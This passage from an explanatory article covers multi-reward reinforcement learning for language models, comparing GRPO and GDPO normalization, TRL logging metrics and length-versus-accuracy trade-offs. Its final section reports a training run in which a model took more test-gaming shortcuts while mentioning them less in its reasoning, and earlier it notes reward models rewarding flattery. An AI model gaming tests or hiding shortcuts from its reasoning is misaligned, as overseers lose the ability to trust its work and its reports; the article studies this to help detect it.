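Here the policy is the language model, and an episode is usually one answer to one question. The model writes the answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reward functions score the finished text, so each reward component gives one number per answer instead of one per step.

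Some reward functions are short programs that might compare the final answer with a known solution, check that the required sections appear in the right order, or count tokens. Style and helpfulness are harder to score with a program, so developers often use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of training recipes, the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from rule-based rewards and a reward for sticking to one language. A later stage trained it to be helpful and harmless.

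Extra rewards can cause new problems. One recipe in the index penalizes wrong answers less when they are longer, to keep the model exploring. Models trained with such length rewards learned to repeat themselves, so the recipe also penalizes repeated phrases.

Many recipes also penalize the model for drifting away from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the same text. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, estimates it for each token from ρ, the starting model's probability divided by the current model's:

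$$\rho - \ln \rho - 1$$

The estimate is zero if the probabilities are equal. If training has doubled a token's probability, ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe multiplies the estimate by 0.001 before subtracting it.

### What TRL records

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page of TRL's documentation from mid-2026, lists the metrics that the library logs without any extra work by the user:

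| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| reward/{name}/mean | Average score from one reward function |
| reward/{name}/std | Standard deviation of that function's scores |
| reward | Average of the weighted sum |
| reward_std | Standard deviation of the weighted sum over the whole batch |
| frac_reward_zero_std | Share of answers in the batch whose group shows no variation in reward |
| completions/mean_length, min_length, max_length | Length of the answers in tokens |
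| kl | Average drift from the starting model |

SMAC users have to edit the environment or write a wrapper to log this much. With two reward functions, you can also calculate their covariance from the logged standard deviations.

TRL subtracts the drift penalty in the training objective, not in the reward, and sets its coefficient to zero by default. Hugging Face cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary, but TRL also doesn't measure drift when the coefficient is zero, so users who keep the default get no drift curve.

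The curves for the separate functions don't always add up to the total. The documentation mentions weights only for the sum, so a reader should multiply each curve by its weight before comparing it with the total. A function can also leave some answers unscored, which is useful when a batch mixes mathematics with open conversation. If a correctness function with a weight of 1 scores half of the answers and gives them 0.8 on average, it adds only 0.4 to the average total.

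The standard deviation of the total reward can be misleading when it is calculated over a whole batch. Suppose every answer to one question scores 0 and every answer to another scores 2. The standard deviation over the batch is 1, even though the scores don't vary within either question. Some libraries instead calculate the deviation for each question and then average, which gives 0 here. For the algorithm that TRL's page describes, 0 is more informative because the model would learn nothing from either question.

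### How GRPO discards the components

That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It does without a value function. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of answers and A is the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With several reward functions, the usual practice is to add the scores and then normalize the sum, as TRL does by default.

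Two answers are each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the first answer scores 0 on both and the second scores 1 on only one, the sums are 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and 1. If the second answer scores 1 on both, the sums are 0 and 2, and their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and 1.

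Normalizing each reward first and adding afterwards keeps the difference:

| Second answer compared with the first | Sums | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on one reward | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Better on both | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Better on one, worse on the other | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO adds an answer's rewards into one score, so the total doesn't show which reward the answer earned, as in SMAC. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which hides how far apart those scores were. SMAC divides every reward on a map by the same constant, so a victory that earns twice as much still counts twice as much.

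Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0 for style, while a wrong answer scores 0 and 0.99. The sums are 1 and 0.99, and GRPO turns the gap of 0.01 into advantages of 1 and −1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this as one of two known weaknesses of summing rewards before normalizing them. The other is that a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the rest.

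### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, built a training method on this point. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them, with weights if the developer wants some rewards to count for more:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

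It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some runs failed to learn. (Liu and colleagues print advantages of 0.71 and 1.41 where the table above has 1 and 2, because they use the sample standard deviation. The ratio is the same.)

The first experiment trained small language models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, depending on the structure of the answer, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool calls matched a reference. Each method was run five times, for 100 training steps with four answers per question. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a public benchmark of tool use. One column shows a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

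| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest, and with a model twice the size it shrank to 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. The variant without division distinguishes sums of 0 and 1 from sums of 0 and 2, yet its models never learned the format. Its correctness reward rose as high as GDPO's during training, so anyone watching only that curve would have missed the failure, which was immediately visible in the format curve.

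GDPO still loses some of the information that summing rewards loses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The rewards sum to 1 for every answer, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. But GDPO's are zero too, because the normalized rewards, (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), cancel exactly.

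Separate normalization can break ties between answers with the same total reward when some rewards vary more than others. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a version of the method to image captions, shows this in general form. Suppose only the first of four answers is correct and only the second and third have the right format. The first three each have a total reward of 1. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.58, while GDPO, before its batch step, gives 0.73 to the correct answer and 0.42 to each of the two correctly formatted ones. The correct answer gets more because correctness was rarer than correct formatting in this group.

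### When a minor reward takes over

The same preference for rare events can work against correctness. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, eight of them correct, and the only answer with a formatting mistake is a correct one. Before the batch step, the advantages are:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong, right format | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct, formatting mistake | −0.88 | −2.87 |

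GDPO pushes the model away from the correct answer that breaks the format almost four times as hard as from a wrong answer. Hardly any answers break the format, so the format reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns the single format error into a large penalty. Giving the format reward a weight of 0.25 would fix the problem in this group by raising the correct answer's advantage to 0.03.

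The problem disappears if all 16 answers have the right format, because every score then equals the mean and the format reward adds nothing to any advantage. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The format reward therefore no longer affects learning once its curve has settled at exactly 1, but at 0.99 it may still occasionally have a large effect.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, attributes a series of failures to this kind of dilution. It reports four attempts with separately normalized rewards. The first, plain GDPO with five rewards, failed. The second was unstable, the third ran out of memory after about 213 steps without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing after about 250 steps. None beat a baseline with a single combined reward. The book advises developers to give side rewards only when the answer is correct.

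Four failed runs are weak evidence against the method, especially since one had an obvious implementation problem. The book also spells out the abbreviation GDPO differently, so its code may not match the published version. The book's advice about side rewards is easier to accept because Liu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their own experiments.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes another fix, which uses the correlations between rewards in the normalization. It can be combined with GDPO, but this may only multiply every advantage in the batch by the same number, and the paper doesn't claim that the combination always helps.

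### Shorter answers, fewer solved problems

Liu and colleagues also tested mathematics, where the rewards conflicted more clearly. They trained three reasoning models for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1, and each model wrote 16 answers per question.

For the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward fell. The model learned to shorten its answers first because that is much easier than solving hard problems.

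In an invented example, a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. During training, accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while the share of short answers rises from 30% to 100%. The average total reward rises from 0.9 to 1.5, which looks like excellent progress and hides the drop in accuracy.

Correctness later recovered, more fully under GDPO. In the GRPO run, it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The longest answer in each batch also grew sharply, even though the average length reward stayed almost perfect. A few very long answers hardly change an average, so it is worth logging the maximum length, as TRL does.

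After training, Liu and colleagues tested the models on five sets of problems and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The hardest set came from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students.

| Model | AIME accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
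| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

All three models became far more concise and solved fewer AIME problems, whichever method trained them. All three improved on two of the other sets, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Average correctness on easy and hard questions combined could therefore rise while a model gets worse at the hard ones. Separate curves by difficulty would show this, much as separate curves for wins and defeats do in StarCraft.

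Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GDPO did better on length in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, but on accuracy it was ahead in ten, behind in four and level in one. The AIME differences are also based on few problems. The 2024 competition had 30, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Changing the weights is a coarse remedy when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

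Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training. With GDPO, AIME accuracy reached 57.7%, a little above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of answers ran over the limit. With GRPO and the same reward, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers ran over.

In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded programs for passing test cases and, only if they were correct, for staying within the length limit. They then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, this made errors rarer on all four benchmarks, but the average share of test cases passed fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. Under GRPO, that share rose on three. With three rewards, the two methods were within a point of each other on test cases passed, although GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong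 answers. This fits the complaint about dilution, since GDPO gave the new reward as much influence as passing the tests.

### Component names and learned judgments

An improving length curve is as ambiguous as a falling ally curve in StarCraft, because a model can write shorter answers by reasoning efficiently or by giving up on hard problems. In both settings, an outcome measured outside the reward, such as the win rate in StarCraft or a language model's accuracy on new problems, helps to show which explanation is right.

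The names of reward components are less reliable in language-model training than in SMAC. SMAC's enemy component is the change in enemy health, read directly from the game, and even the shield-regeneration exploit came from how SMAC combined its measurements, not from an error in them. The "bug" reward in the programming experiment only checks for compilation and runtime errors, so a program that runs without errors but prints the wrong answer earns it in full.

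When a reward is given only under some condition, its curve also reflects how often that condition is met. Suppose a model earns a length reward of 1 for each answer that is both correct and short. If it gets 50% of problems right and 90% of its correct answers are short, the reward averages 0.45. If it later gets 60% right but only 75% of those answers are short, the average is still 0.45, even though its correct answers have become longer. Logging plain token counts avoids this confusion.

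Learned rewards are harder to check because no formula defines what they measure. A reward model for helpfulness may also reward length, confidence or flattery, so a rising curve could mean that the answers are more helpful or that the policy has learned other ways to raise its score. To find out, researchers can ask people to compare answers from early and late in training without telling them which is which.

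The size of a learned score is also unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reward models are trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality for one kind of answer and no difference for another. In SMAC's enemy component, by contrast, ten points always mean ten points of health. The guide describes GOPO, a method that keeps only the ranking of answers within each group. Ranking removes the arbitrary units, but it can't help if the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

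### Training that taught silence

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and training can put pressure on that reasoning as well as on the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, estimates the effect of this pressure from an existing small training run. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem.

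Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the report. The run was not part of any production model.

| Change during training | Figure |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model took more shortcuts and left a larger share of them out of its reasoning. Because it wrote much less about shortcuts, anyone watching only the reasoning would have seen a success. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

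Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the pressure made shortcuts more common, since a model can also learn to take shortcuts from the reward for passing its tests.

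Once training discourages certain words, their absence is no longer evidence of good behaviour. Google could see the extra shortcuts because it examined the solutions separately from the reasoning. The two can also be kept separate in a training log by plotting a curve for each.
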